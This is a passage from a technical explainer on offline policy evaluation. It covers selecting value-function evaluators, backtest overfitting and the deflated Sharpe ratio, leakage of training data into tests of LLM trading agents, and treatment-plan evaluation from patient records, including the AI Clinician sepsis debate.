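BCQ and PQL learn value functions and assume that the state captures everything relevant, which was false in this version of the simulator. When the experimenters changed the simulator so that the assumption held, PQL reached 100.0 and its validation estimate was 2.7 too low. The method with eligible actions then reached 89.5, and its estimate was 5.1 too high. A separate validation set didn't ensure an accurate estimate for most of these methods, and the best method depended on what the state recorded.

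### Who tunes the evaluator?

Learning algorithms have settings, such as the size of a neural network, the number of training steps and the strength of a penalty. Each combination may produce a different policy, so someone has to choose one. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, observe that most papers on offline learning make this choice by trying the policies in the real environment or simulator, which a user with only fixed data can't do. They cite conservative Q-learning (CQL), a well-known pessimistic method whose developers tuned its step size this way.

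An offline evaluator could make the choice instead, but most evaluators have settings that must be chosen too. Plain importance weighting has none, but its error can grow exponentially with the horizon. Fitted Q evaluation needs a set of candidate functions and a training procedure. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*. They study how to choose between evaluators that have already produced their value functions.

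This can be hard even when one of two functions is exactly right. Suppose every run begins in the same state and moves to a good or a bad state with equal probability. The good state gives a reward of 1, and every other reward is 0.

| | Start | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value function | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Wrong candidate | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

For the true function, the squared one-step error is 0.25 at the first step and zero at the second. The first error arises because the next state is worth 0.50 more or less than expected. If the data contain equally many records of the two steps, the average is 0.125. The wrong candidate's average is 0.068, because its values differ less between the good and bad states. It is therefore selected for its lower error, although it overestimates the policy's value by 0.10. More data, held out or not, would not change the result.

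The cause is again the variance that squaring adds to the error. With many states, removing that variance requires fitting a separate regression for each candidate, and each regression has its own settings.

### Letting the candidates test each other

Tournament methods avoid both the variance and the extra regressions. The LSTD-Tournament method that Liu, Zhao and colleagues propose gives each candidate f the score

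largest value over all candidates g of |average of g(s, a) × (f(s, a) − r − f(s′, π))|,

where future rewards may also be discounted. It selects the candidate with the lowest score. The one-step errors are multiplied by g but not squared, so random variation in the next state averages out. The true function has an average error of zero for every state and action, so its score tends to zero as the data grow.

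In the example, the wrong candidate has an average one-step error of 0.10 at the start, −0.25 in the good state and 0.25 in the bad one. With the true function as g, the average is

½ × 0.50 × 0.10 + ¼ × 1 × (−0.25) + ¼ × 0 × 0.25 = −0.0375.

The wrong candidate's score is therefore 0.0375, and the true function is selected. Multiplying the wrong candidate's errors by its own values would not have been enough, because the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, leaving only −0.001.

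If the true function is among the candidates, LSTD-Tournament's error in the estimated value shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes 4 times as much data. The earlier pairwise method by Xie and Jiang groups states to which the candidates give similar values, and its error bound takes 16 times as much data to halve. But LSTD-Tournament's bound can become very large if two candidates are nearly proportional, which might happen if they are versions of the same evaluator with slightly different settings.

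Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, instead multiply the errors by the difference f − g. When g is the true function, this difference equals f's error in value. In the example, the three terms are then all positive and add up to 0.036, so they don't cancel. The method also subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference, to allow for lists in which no candidate is exactly right.

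Van der Laan and colleagues' guarantee can hold even for nearly proportional candidates, but it requires a condition on how the recursion behaves under the data distribution. Another version avoids that condition by weighting the records to match the target policy's occupancy, but the analyst then has to estimate the occupancy ratio, which is a further evaluation problem. They also offer a tournament for choosing between estimates of that ratio.

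### What the experiments on evaluators found

Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested several selection methods on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They created 15 versions of the simulator with different strengths of gravity and another 15 with different amounts of random noise. Within each group, one version stood in for the real world and generated 3,200 recorded steps. They used all 15 versions to calculate candidate value functions, averaging 128 simulated runs from each starting point. They knew which candidate was right, so they could measure how far each method's choice was from the true values of ten target policies.

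LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable method. Others sometimes did better, but failed badly when a different version of the simulator served as the real environment. One common method, which picks the simulator whose predicted next states are closest to the recorded ones, did poorly when there was a lot of noise. Xie and Jiang's pairwise method mostly led to the same choices as the squared one-step error. In a smaller test with five candidates, LSTD-Tournament also generally beat methods that had access to the simulators themselves, which surprised the experimenters.

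The hardest lists contained candidates that differed moderately. Choosing the wrong one of three very similar candidates mattered little, and the right one was easy to identify when the three were very different.

The data in these tests came from a randomised version of one of the policies in the study. With data from a deliberately different policy, no method did consistently well, and in one case LSTD-Tournament did worse than choosing at random. In later tests by van der Laan and colleagues, their unweighted method was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament on Hopper and about as accurate on DeepOPE, a standard collection of evaluation problems.

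### How well offline scores rank policies

An evaluator can help with tuning if it ranks the policies in roughly the right order, even if its value estimates are inaccurate. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on two Atari games. They trained 90 policies with CQL, varying the number of training steps and the strength of its pessimism, and scored each with fitted Q evaluation on five datasets. The scores had little relation to the policies' true performance, even though the datasets came from a standard benchmark and were not designed to be difficult. The paper also cites a more favourable study by Paine and colleagues, in which fitted Q evaluation was useful for selection but one-step errors were not.

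Offline scores can work well when the policies differ a lot. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) used the same historical data with different training settings to train policies that decide how long buses should wait at stops so that they stay evenly spaced. The policies fell into a clearly good and a clearly bad group, and the average value predicted by each policy's own value function at the end of training was enough to tell the groups apart. Four of the five highest-scoring policies kept the buses more evenly spaced than a policy trained through live interaction, for given limits on waiting time. Separating two distinct groups is easier than ranking similar policies, and it doesn't require the predicted values to be accurate.

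The CartPole study in *NFQ2.0* concerns a harder choice, between successive versions of one policy. Three training runs on the same 134 stored episodes all produced good policies after 64 to 80 updates, but two of them had visibly deteriorated before 400 updates. The training error didn't help the experimenters decide when to stop, because every update changed the values that the network was supposed to predict. The spread between the lowest, average and highest predicted costs gave a rough idea of when to begin live tests, but interpreting it required some knowledge of the costs to expect from a good policy.

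Short live tests can also produce selection error. In one training run on the physical CartPole, the version saved after 74 episodes had the lowest cost in its single test and stabilised the pole in 59 steps. In five longer tests it took 76 steps on average, although harder starting positions may explain some of the difference. The version saved after 134 episodes took 71 steps and then held the pole more steadily. The version saved after 105 episodes looked fine in its single test but let the pole fall in several of the longer ones.

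### How much data selection needs

In the worst case, picking the best of several policies is no easier than estimating all their values. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues prove this by adding an option with a fixed reward, which is also how a learning method can be turned into an evaluation method. A selection method that worked with little data on every problem would therefore give an evaluation method that also worked with little data on every problem.

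Without assumptions about coverage or the environment, selection can take at least about

A^(H−1)/ε²

episodes, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. With two actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, that is about 52 million.

If every candidate can be evaluated accurately, choosing among them takes only slightly more data than evaluating one, because the amount needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But the data must cover all the candidates, including the bad ones.

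Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues also propose selecting by an estimate of the one-step error with the variance removed. For each candidate value function, their method fits a regression that predicts the reward plus the next state's value. The analyst can tune this regression with ordinary held-out data, because neither the values to predict nor the variance that squaring adds depends on the regression's settings. The method generally needs stronger assumptions than evaluation, but can work with less data when they hold.

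## What does a backtest of a trading strategy establish?

Traders can compare far more candidate policies than websites or hospitals can, because a price history usually shows what each candidate would have earned. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, define a backtest as a historical simulation of an algorithmic investment strategy. At each past date, the program gives the strategy the information available at the time, notes the position it takes, and calculates the result from the next price change:

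profit = position × return − trading costs.

If a share rose by 2% the next day, $10,000 invested in it would have earned $200, a bet of the same size against it would have lost $200, and staying out would have earned nothing. Unlike the website's log, which had no rewards for C, an analyst can use a price history to calculate the reward for every position, whether or not anyone took it. The analyst therefore needs no behaviour policy or importance weights.

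A backtest works only if the trader's orders are too small to move prices. The market then develops the same way whatever the strategy does, and the strategy's holdings can be calculated from its trades.

Four other conditions matter more for such a trader. The future has to resemble the past, the simulated costs have to be realistic, each decision must use only information available at the time, and the analyst has to know how many strategies were tried before this one was chosen.

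Past prices can't establish the first condition. A trader has a single history, in which a crash may occur only once or twice, whereas a test set of photographs can contain thousands of independent examples. Markets also change in response to traders. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) points out that competition weakens the patterns that strategies try to exploit.

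### When orders move the price or go unfilled

Large orders push the price against the trader, an effect called market impact. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, models the impact on each order as

daily volatility × √(order size / average daily volume).

Suppose a share has a daily volatility of 2%, and a strategy gains 0.50% per trade before costs. It pays 0.05% in other costs when it buys and again when it sells.

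| Order as a share of daily volume | Impact of buying and selling | Net gain per trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.36% |
| 0.25% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 1% | 0.40% | 0 |
| 4% | 0.80% | −0.40% |

The same strategy is profitable for a small account and loses money for a large fund. The fund can't estimate its price impact from past prices alone, because those prices formed without its orders. It needs records of orders that someone actually placed, including orders as large as the ones it plans to place. If the fund's own orders never exceeded 0.1% of daily volume, its estimate for an order of 4% depends entirely on the formula. If the true impact is twice the estimate, the strategy breaks even at 0.25% of daily volume instead of 1%. Wang's simulation largely avoids this problem by starting each account with $100,000 and limiting orders to 1% of daily volume.

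Coverage also matters for orders that may not be filled. Suppose a trader offers $99.90 each day for one share priced at $100. On 30 of 100 days, the price falls to exactly $99.90 and rebounds, which would earn a buyer 10 cents. On 20 days it falls further, which would cost a buyer 8 cents. A backtest that counts the order as filled on all 50 days shows a total profit of $1.40. But if other buyers are ahead in the queue, the order may be filled only on the 20 bad days, for a loss of $1.60. The price history is the same in both cases, and only real orders would show on which days the trader's order is filled.

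### How precisely a backtest measures performance

Investors usually judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which compares its average return with its risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average excess return / standard deviation of excess returns) × √(returns per year).

A strategy's excess return is its return minus that of a safe asset such as Treasury bills. A strategy with an excess return of 8% a year and an annual standard deviation of 16% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

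If returns are independent and normally distributed, the estimated annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1/√y, where y is the number of years of data. Five years of data give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.88, and one year gives an interval about 3.9 wide. Wang used a resampling method to compute intervals for 26 simulated trading runs and found the same median width. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 15 years of data before its estimate would typically differ significantly from zero.

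Recording prices every minute instead of every day makes the estimate of volatility more precise but hardly improves the estimate of average return. The average return over a period depends only on how much the strategy's value changed between the start and the end.

### The best of 45 worthless strategies

For the highest of several Sharpe ratios, the selection error from the previous section applies, with 1/√y as the standard error. Bailey and colleagues use an approximation that is sharper than the bound given there. For N independent strategies with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the best one has an average estimate of

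(1/√y) × [0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(N × e))],

where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, and e is about 2.718. With N = 45, the bracket is 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40 = 2.24. Dividing by √5 gives 1.00, so a trader with five years of data who tries 45 worthless strategies should expect the best to show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.

For a single strategy chosen in advance, the same result would be statistically significant at the 5% level. An investor who sees only the winning backtest can't tell whether the strategy was chosen in advance or selected as the best of several.

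| Independent worthless strategies tried | Years of data for which the best averages a Sharpe ratio of 1 |
|---|---|
| 7 | 2 |
| 45 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 24 |

Even a simple strategy can produce many trials. Bailey and colleagues note that seven settings with two options each give 128 combinations. If these were independent, the highest Sharpe ratio among them would average above 2.6 on one year of data.

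Real trials are rarely independent, because similar settings produce similar trades. In another example, Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and searched 8,800 monthly trading rules for the best one. The rules varied in the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule bought on the eleventh business day of the month and held for four days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.27, and a standard test gave a probability of less than 1% that the true ratio was below zero. By the formula above, the best ratio would average about 1.9 among 8,800 independent rules and 1.27 among about 100. This was only one random series, but it shows that the number of independent trials can be hard to determine even with a complete list of trials.

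### Correcting for the search

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for the number of trials and for returns that are not normally distributed. Their method first calculates a threshold SR₀, the Sharpe ratio expected from the best of N worthless strategies. This is the bracket in the formula above multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

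Φ((SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + ¼(kurtosis − 1) × SR²)).

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, T is the number of returns, and both Sharpe ratios are per period instead of per year. Skewness is negative if large losses are more common than large gains. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if extreme returns are more common.

Suppose the best of 45 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over 60 months, and the threshold is 1.0. With normal returns, the deflated ratio is 0.86, which is below the usual cutoff of 0.95. If the strategy makes small, steady gains and occasional large losses, with a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, the deflated ratio falls to 0.77.

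*How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists reading the deflated ratio as the probability that the strategy is good among the common errors in interpreting Sharpe ratios. One minus the deflated ratio, here 14%, is also not the probability that luck alone would produce such a winner. With 45 independent worthless strategies and normal returns, the best reaches 1.5 in only about 3% of five-year histories. The two figures differ because the formula compares the winner with the average best result but uses the standard error of a single strategy, which is larger than the spread of the best result. With many independent trials, a threshold of 0.95 is therefore much stricter than an ordinary 5% test. The deflated ratio also depends on an accurate N, and an analyst who forgets half of the trials will set SR₀ too low.

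The reality check, published by the econometrician Halbert White in 2000, tests whether the best strategy beats a benchmark by more than luck would explain. It requires the returns of every strategy tried, but not a count of independent trials. The analyst subtracts each strategy's average advantage over the benchmark from its returns, so that none has any real advantage left. The analyst then draws blocks of days at random, using the same days for every strategy, and records the best strategy's average. Repeating this thousands of times shows how good the best result would be by luck alone. Two strategies that make nearly the same trades remain nearly identical in every draw, so the test accounts for their overlap.

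The reality check assumes that returns behave the same way throughout the history and that the influence of past returns fades within a block. It also treats strategies that clearly lost money as if they had matched the benchmark. Adding many bad and volatile strategies to the list can therefore keep the test from detecting a good one.

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) addresses a different question, namely whether choosing the best past performer helps at all. Bailey and colleagues define it as the probability that the winner on one set of data performs below the median of all candidates on another. They estimate it as follows:

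1. They line up the returns of all the strategies and divide the history into an even number of blocks, usually 16.
2. They select the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio on half of the blocks.
3. They check whether it ranks below the median on the other half.
4. They repeat this for every way of choosing half of the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways, and the PBO is the share in which the winner ranks below the median.

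Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy if its PBO is above 0.05. But the PBO depends on how the candidates rank against each other, not on whether they make money. It averages about 0.5 whether all the candidates are worthless or all are equally profitable. If they are equally profitable, the selected strategy is worth using even though the selection accomplished nothing. The PBO can also be low when the selected strategy loses money, because the best of several losing strategies can consistently rank first. Bailey and colleagues therefore also report how often the strategy selected on one half of the data loses money on the other half.

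The procedure weights every block equally and assumes that the Sharpe ratio is meaningful when computed on half of the history. Like the other corrections, it requires the analyst to include the failed trials. None of the three can detect an error that affects the whole history, such as an unrealistic estimate of trading costs.

### What happened to 888 algorithms

*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell et al., 2016) compared backtests of 888 algorithms with their results on at least six months of data from after each algorithm was developed. The algorithms were written by users of Quantopian, a website for developing trading strategies. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance (R² < 0.025).

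Overfitting isn't the only possible reason for such a weak relationship. Six months of data give a Sharpe ratio with a standard error of about 1.4, so even a strategy with a lasting advantage often does badly over such a period. If true Sharpe ratios have variance v across strategies, the expected correlation between a backtest of y₁ years and a later period of y₂ years is

v / √((v + 1/y₁) × (v + 1/y₂)).

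If true Sharpe ratios vary across algorithms with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation between the Sharpe ratio in a five-year backtest and the Sharpe ratio over the next six months is only 0.25, even without overfitting. The study shows that a high Sharpe ratio in a backtest is a poor guide to the following months, but it does not show that the algorithms had no lasting advantage.

The paper also found that the more backtests a user had run while developing an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest, which is more direct evidence of overfitting. Volatility and the largest fall from a peak predicted later performance better than the Sharpe ratio did, and a machine-learning model that combined many features of the backtests reached an R² of 0.17 on algorithms held out from its training.

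### Information from the future

Even a single strategy, tried once, can look profitable if its backtest uses information from the future. Wang tests a strategy on news headlines from 2026. It buys a share for one day after a headline reports good earnings or a better outlook, and bets against it after bad news. If the backtest matches headlines to prices by date and trades at the closing price, the strategy earns 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines appeared after the market had closed, so no trader could have acted on them at that price. When Wang used the publication times and traded at the next opening price, the strategy lost 0.07% per trade.

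The choice of shares can also leak information about the future into a backtest. Wang's 56 companies were large in 2026, but nobody knew in 2020 which companies would still be large six years later. Investing equally in all 56 would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

Wang checks for leaks by replaying a strategy's recorded decisions on copies of the market in which everything after a certain day is random. The information supplied up to that day must stay identical. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang had planted when the random part began on a day the strategy made a decision. When the random part began at fixed points in the period instead, the check missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

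A holdout period doesn't help if the strategy's designer already knows what happened in it. Bailey and colleagues make this point about experienced researchers, who know how markets behaved in the years set aside for testing and may use that knowledge without noticing.

### Trading agents that may remember the test period

Large language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because their training data may contain news and prices from the test period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which was not significantly different from zero.

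*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites *Profit Mirage*, which found that the Sharpe ratios of LLM trading agents fell by 51% to 62% after the training cutoff. Markets also differ between periods, so the models' memory of past events may not explain the whole fall. The cutoff date can also be uncertain. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) cites evidence that a model's effective cutoff can be months earlier than the date its developer reports, and *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) notes that some models have information about events after their stated cutoff.

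Early tests of these agents were also very short. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) repeated a six-month test of an agent called FinMem. Its developers had reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for trading Tesla shares, but the repeat produced 0.93 with one language model and 0.40 with another. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio measured over six months is about 1.4, so even the original result was barely distinguishable from zero.

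Li, Kim and colleagues then built FINSABER, a system for backtesting over two decades. It selects shares from historical lists of S&P 500 companies, including those that later left the stock market, so the test doesn't favour survivors. They compared FinMem and another agent, FinAgent, with holding the same shares, simple trading rules, statistical forecasts and reinforcement learning. When the shares were selected at random, holding them had the highest average Sharpe ratio, 0.315, followed by a standard statistical forecasting method at 0.255. The agents did worse, even though their language models may have seen some of the test data in training, which should have helped them.

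Testing only after the cutoff avoids most of the memory problem but leaves less data. StockBench, a benchmark described in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), used shares in the Dow Jones index over five months of 2025. Wang's test covered three longer periods and six models, with weekly decisions. Wang repeated each test with company names and dates hidden, to make it harder for the models to identify periods covered in their training data. The table shows the blind results, averaged for each model.

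| Test | Period | Baseline | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINSABER, random shares | 2004–2024 | Sharpe ratio 0.315 | FinAgent 0.094, FinMem −0.253 |
| StockBench | March–July 2025 | Buying and holding | Most did worse |
| Wang, rising market | January–November 2026 | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% |
| Wang, falling market | 2022 | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% |
| Wang, crash and rebound | 2020 | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% |

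Wang compared the agents with the S&P 500 fund. They beat it in 2022 mainly because they kept about half of their money out of shares. To separate such effects from skill at choosing shares, Wang estimated each run's alpha, the part of the return that exposure to the market and to common investment styles doesn't explain. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year.

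A single run could hardly have shown skill, however, because its alpha had a typical standard error of 7.2% a year, so only an alpha of about 14% would have been significant. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The average alpha over all runs is stronger evidence, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Wang also compared each decision with choosing a random share from the same industry on the same day. The runs ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices on average, where 50 would mean no skill.

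### Finding a profitable strategy and showing that it is profitable

Suppose a trader has five years of data and tries 45 independent strategies, one with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and 44 that are worthless. The good strategy has the best backtest about 52% of the time, while a random choice would pick it 2% of the time. So the search helps the trader, even without knowing how many strategies were tried. Moderate errors in the simulated costs don't matter much either, if they affect all the strategies about equally.

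On average, the winning backtest has a Sharpe ratio of about 1.2, but the winner's true ratio is about 0.5. Even the good strategy has only about a 5% chance of reaching a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95, and the trader would need about 15 years of data to raise that chance to 50%. The trader could instead commit to one strategy now and test only that strategy on future prices. The number of earlier trials would then no longer matter, and the good strategy would have a 50% chance of passing an ordinary one-sided 5% test after about 2.7 years.

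A backtest can find a profitable strategy only if at least one candidate has an advantage large enough to stand out from the others' lucky results. Showing that the strategy is profitable requires either a complete record of the trials or data that played no part in the choice. The test must also use realistic costs and only information that was available at the time, and the market must continue to behave as it did. A trader whose orders are large enough to move prices also needs evidence from real orders of that size.

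## What does it take to evaluate a treatment plan from patient records?

A patient's record, unlike a price history, shows only what followed the decisions people actually made. To estimate what a treatment plan would achieve, an analyst has to find patients whose care happened to follow the plan and adjust for how they differ from other patients.

Evaluating a treatment plan is easiest when the plan is fixed in advance. HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, and for many years doctors used the number of these cells per microlitre of blood to decide when to start treatment. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how many patients would die under the plan "start treatment when the count falls below 350". The estimate depends on three assumptions.

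The plan has to be well defined. "Start below 350" doesn't specify how soon treatment must begin or what to do if a drug causes severe side effects. *Comparison of 3 Linezolid Management Strategies for Peripheral Neuropathy* compares three plans for tuberculosis patients whose medicine has damaged their nerves, and all three let doctors change the medicine if certain other side effects require it. Analysts who make different choices about such details are estimating the values of different plans.

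The records must also meet a condition that medical statisticians call positivity: every action the plan calls for must have had some chance of being taken in the patients it is meant for. Here, some patients with counts above 350 must have waited, and some must have started promptly once their counts fell below 350. The records don't need to include anyone who started at 600, because the plan never calls for that.

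Whether records satisfy positivity depends largely on the guidelines of the time. According to *Assessing index CD4 and associated outcomes at 1-year*, South Africa's guidelines set the CD4 threshold for starting treatment at 200 in 2004 and later raised it to 350, and in 2015 the World Health Organization advised treatment at any count. A clinic that strictly followed the 2004 guideline would have no records of patients who started at 350, and one that strictly followed the 2015 advice would have no records of patients who waited. Positivity therefore depends on doctors disagreeing, patients delaying or guidelines changing.

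Finally, the records for every decision must include all confounders, meaning anything that influenced both treatment and outcome. The CD4 count is a confounder because doctors treated patients with low counts sooner, and those patients were also more likely to die. Ignoring the count can therefore make treatment look harmful. But treatment also raises later counts, so comparing only patients with equal later counts hides part of its benefit. *Antiretroviral Therapy and Mortality in Rural South Africa* gives this as the reason ordinary statistical adjustment fails when treatment changes over time. The analyst has to adjust for the count before each decision without adjusting for that decision's effect on later counts.

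### Imitating a trial

In target trial emulation, the analyst writes down the randomised trial that would answer the question and then imitates it with existing records. *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data* stresses that patients must become eligible, receive a plan and begin follow-up at the same moment, called time zero.

Suppose time zero is when a patient's count first falls below 500, and the analyst wants to compare starting treatment within six months with waiting until the count falls below 350. At time zero, every untreated patient's record is compatible with both plans. Sorting patients by what they did later can make a useless treatment appear to have an effect. For example, suppose treatment is useless, 10 of 100 patients die in the first six months before anyone starts, half of the 90 survivors then start, and nobody else dies. Sorting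 by later treatment would show no deaths among 45 treated patients and 10 among 55 untreated ones. This error is called immortal time bias because patients had to survive the six months to be counted as treated.

The usual solution is cloning, censoring and weighting. The analyst makes a copy of each patient for every plan, and stops following (censors) a copy when the patient's treatment departs from that copy's plan. Both plans in the table allow a six-month grace period for starting treatment.

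| Patient | What happened | Copy for "start below 500" | Copy for "start below 350" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Started in month 2 at a count of 450 | Followed to the end | Censored in month 2 |
| 2 | Count stayed above 350, never started | Censored after month 6 | Followed to the end |
| 3 | Died untreated in month 4 at a count of 420 | Death counts | Death counts |
| 4 | Fell below 350 in month 14, started in month 16 | Censored after month 6 | Followed to the end |
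| 5 | Fell below 350 in month 10, never started | Censored after month 6 | Censored after month 16 |

The death of Patient 3 counts under both plans because the patient had not yet deviated from either. *Fluoropyrimidine Chemotherapy and the Risk of Death and Cardiovascular Events* handles deaths between a cancer diagnosis and the start of chemotherapy in the same way.

Censoring creates a new problem because the patients who keep to a plan may differ from those who leave it. Suppose 100 patients are alive after six months and all keep to their plan from then on. Half of them had counts above 425 at time zero, and these patients were less likely to start early.

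| Count at time zero | First six months | Patients | Later deaths | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 425 | Started | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Below 425 | Started | 40 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Above 425 | Waited | 40 | 6 | 1.25 |
| Below 425 | Waited | 10 | 3 | 5 |

With the weights in the table, 15% of patients die after starting early and 22.5% after waiting. Without the weights, the two plans look equally good, with 9 deaths among 50 patients each. Only 10 of the 50 patients with higher counts started early, so the weights count each of them as five.

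This is importance weighting, with the probabilities of the doctors' treatment choices estimated from the records. If a plan only specifies when to start one treatment, patients can deviate from it at only a few points, so the analyst has few weights to multiply. A grace period also makes the plan easier to follow. For example, *Target Trial Emulation Using Hospital-Based Observational Data* uses a two-day grace period for starting a treatment in patients hospitalized with COVID-19. A plan that prescribes a dose every few hours is much harder to evaluate this way.

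### HIV treatment plans and a trial

In 2011, the HIV-CAUSAL Collaboration, which pools patient records from Europe and the United States, used this kind of method to compare CD4 thresholds for starting treatment. It analyzed 8,392 patients whose counts had fallen below 500. Waiting until 350 instead of starting at 500 raised the estimated rate of AIDS or death by 38% (95% interval, 23% to 56%). The estimated rate of death alone was only 1% higher (95% interval, 16% lower to 22% higher).

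*When to start antiretroviral therapy* (Lundgren, Babiker and colleagues, 2013) still described starting treatment at CD4 counts above 350 as controversial for patients without symptoms. The START trial, published in 2015, randomly assigned 4,685 people with counts above 500 to start at once or to wait until their counts fell to 350. Forty-two of those who started at once became seriously ill or died, compared with 96 of those who waited.

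Starting earlier was better in both the records and the trial, but the size of the benefit differed. Waiting multiplied the rate of bad outcomes by 1.38 in the records and by about 2.3 in the trial. The two figures measure different things, because people in the trial's early group started at counts above 500 and the trial also counted serious diseases other than AIDS. The comparison therefore supports starting earlier more strongly than it supports any particular estimate of the benefit.

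### The AI Clinician

A program that learns a treatment plan from patient records may produce one that few of those patients followed. The best-known example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about how much of each to give.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues learned a treatment policy from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). They took up to 72 hours of each record, divided it into four-hour steps, and sorted patients into 750 states based on 48 variables. Five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors gave 25 possible actions. The reward was 100 if a patient survived and −100 if a patient died, with a small discount for later outcomes.

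They learned 500 policies, each from a different random sample of the Boston data, and estimated each policy's value on the patients left out of its sample. They chose the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on that value and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States. Its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. With these rewards, a value of 84.5 means that at most about 8% of patients would die, whereas 16.4% of the patients in the test data died in hospital.

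The separate test data protect the estimate from selection error, but not from poor coverage. The evaluation used weighted importance sampling over whole runs. To avoid giving zero weight to every patient whose doctors departed from the policy even once, Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a softened version that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. This helps less than it seems to, because if doctors were equally likely to choose the recommended action and another one, choosing the other just once still makes the patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than choosing the recommended action would.

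Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had already examined this problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, using records from the same Boston database. The team, which included three of the AI Clinician's developers, learned a similar policy, set aside 3,855 patients for testing and counted how many had received exactly the treatment that each of two policies recommended.

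| Test patients | Number | Average stay in four-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| Treated throughout as the learned policy advises | 25 | 3.7 |
| Treated throughout with the doctors' commonest action for each state | 167 | 6 |
| All | 3,855 | 13 |

An estimate for the learned policy would therefore rest on fewer than 1% of the patients, and on unusually short stays. The effective sample size is at most 25. Even the policy closest to what doctors usually did matched only 4% of patients, so the main difficulty was the number of consecutive decisions rather than anything unusual about the learned policy.

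With so few matches, the method can favour absurd policies. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' comparisons, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to be the best policy, because the only patients who matched it were those who never received either, and they were less ill from the start. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out a similar result in the AI Clinician paper, where giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most of the 500 models. They argued that when a policy recommends something different from what the doctors did in difficult cases, the evaluation can leave those cases out.

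In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug policy had been judged only on the healthiest patients. They said this was not true of the AI Clinician, which recommends vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. But any policy can benefit from this bias if its recommendations match the treatment given more often for patients who were likely to survive anyway than for other patients.

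The reply also defended the policy's coverage. The developers had limited the policy to actions that doctors took reasonably often, and in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. That limit makes it safer to learn from the data, but it does little to make whole-run weighting more reliable. Even if doctors took the recommended action 80% of the time at every step, only about 5% of patients would match the policy for 13 steps.

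Komorowski and colleagues added that when they simulated the doctors' own policy, their model of the patients predicted a mortality of 22.47%, almost exactly the actual 22.5%. This tests the model well for common treatments but not for rarer ones. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had tested a different model on only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. Both objections are fair, but neither affects the problem with the weights.

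### Agreement with the policy is not enough

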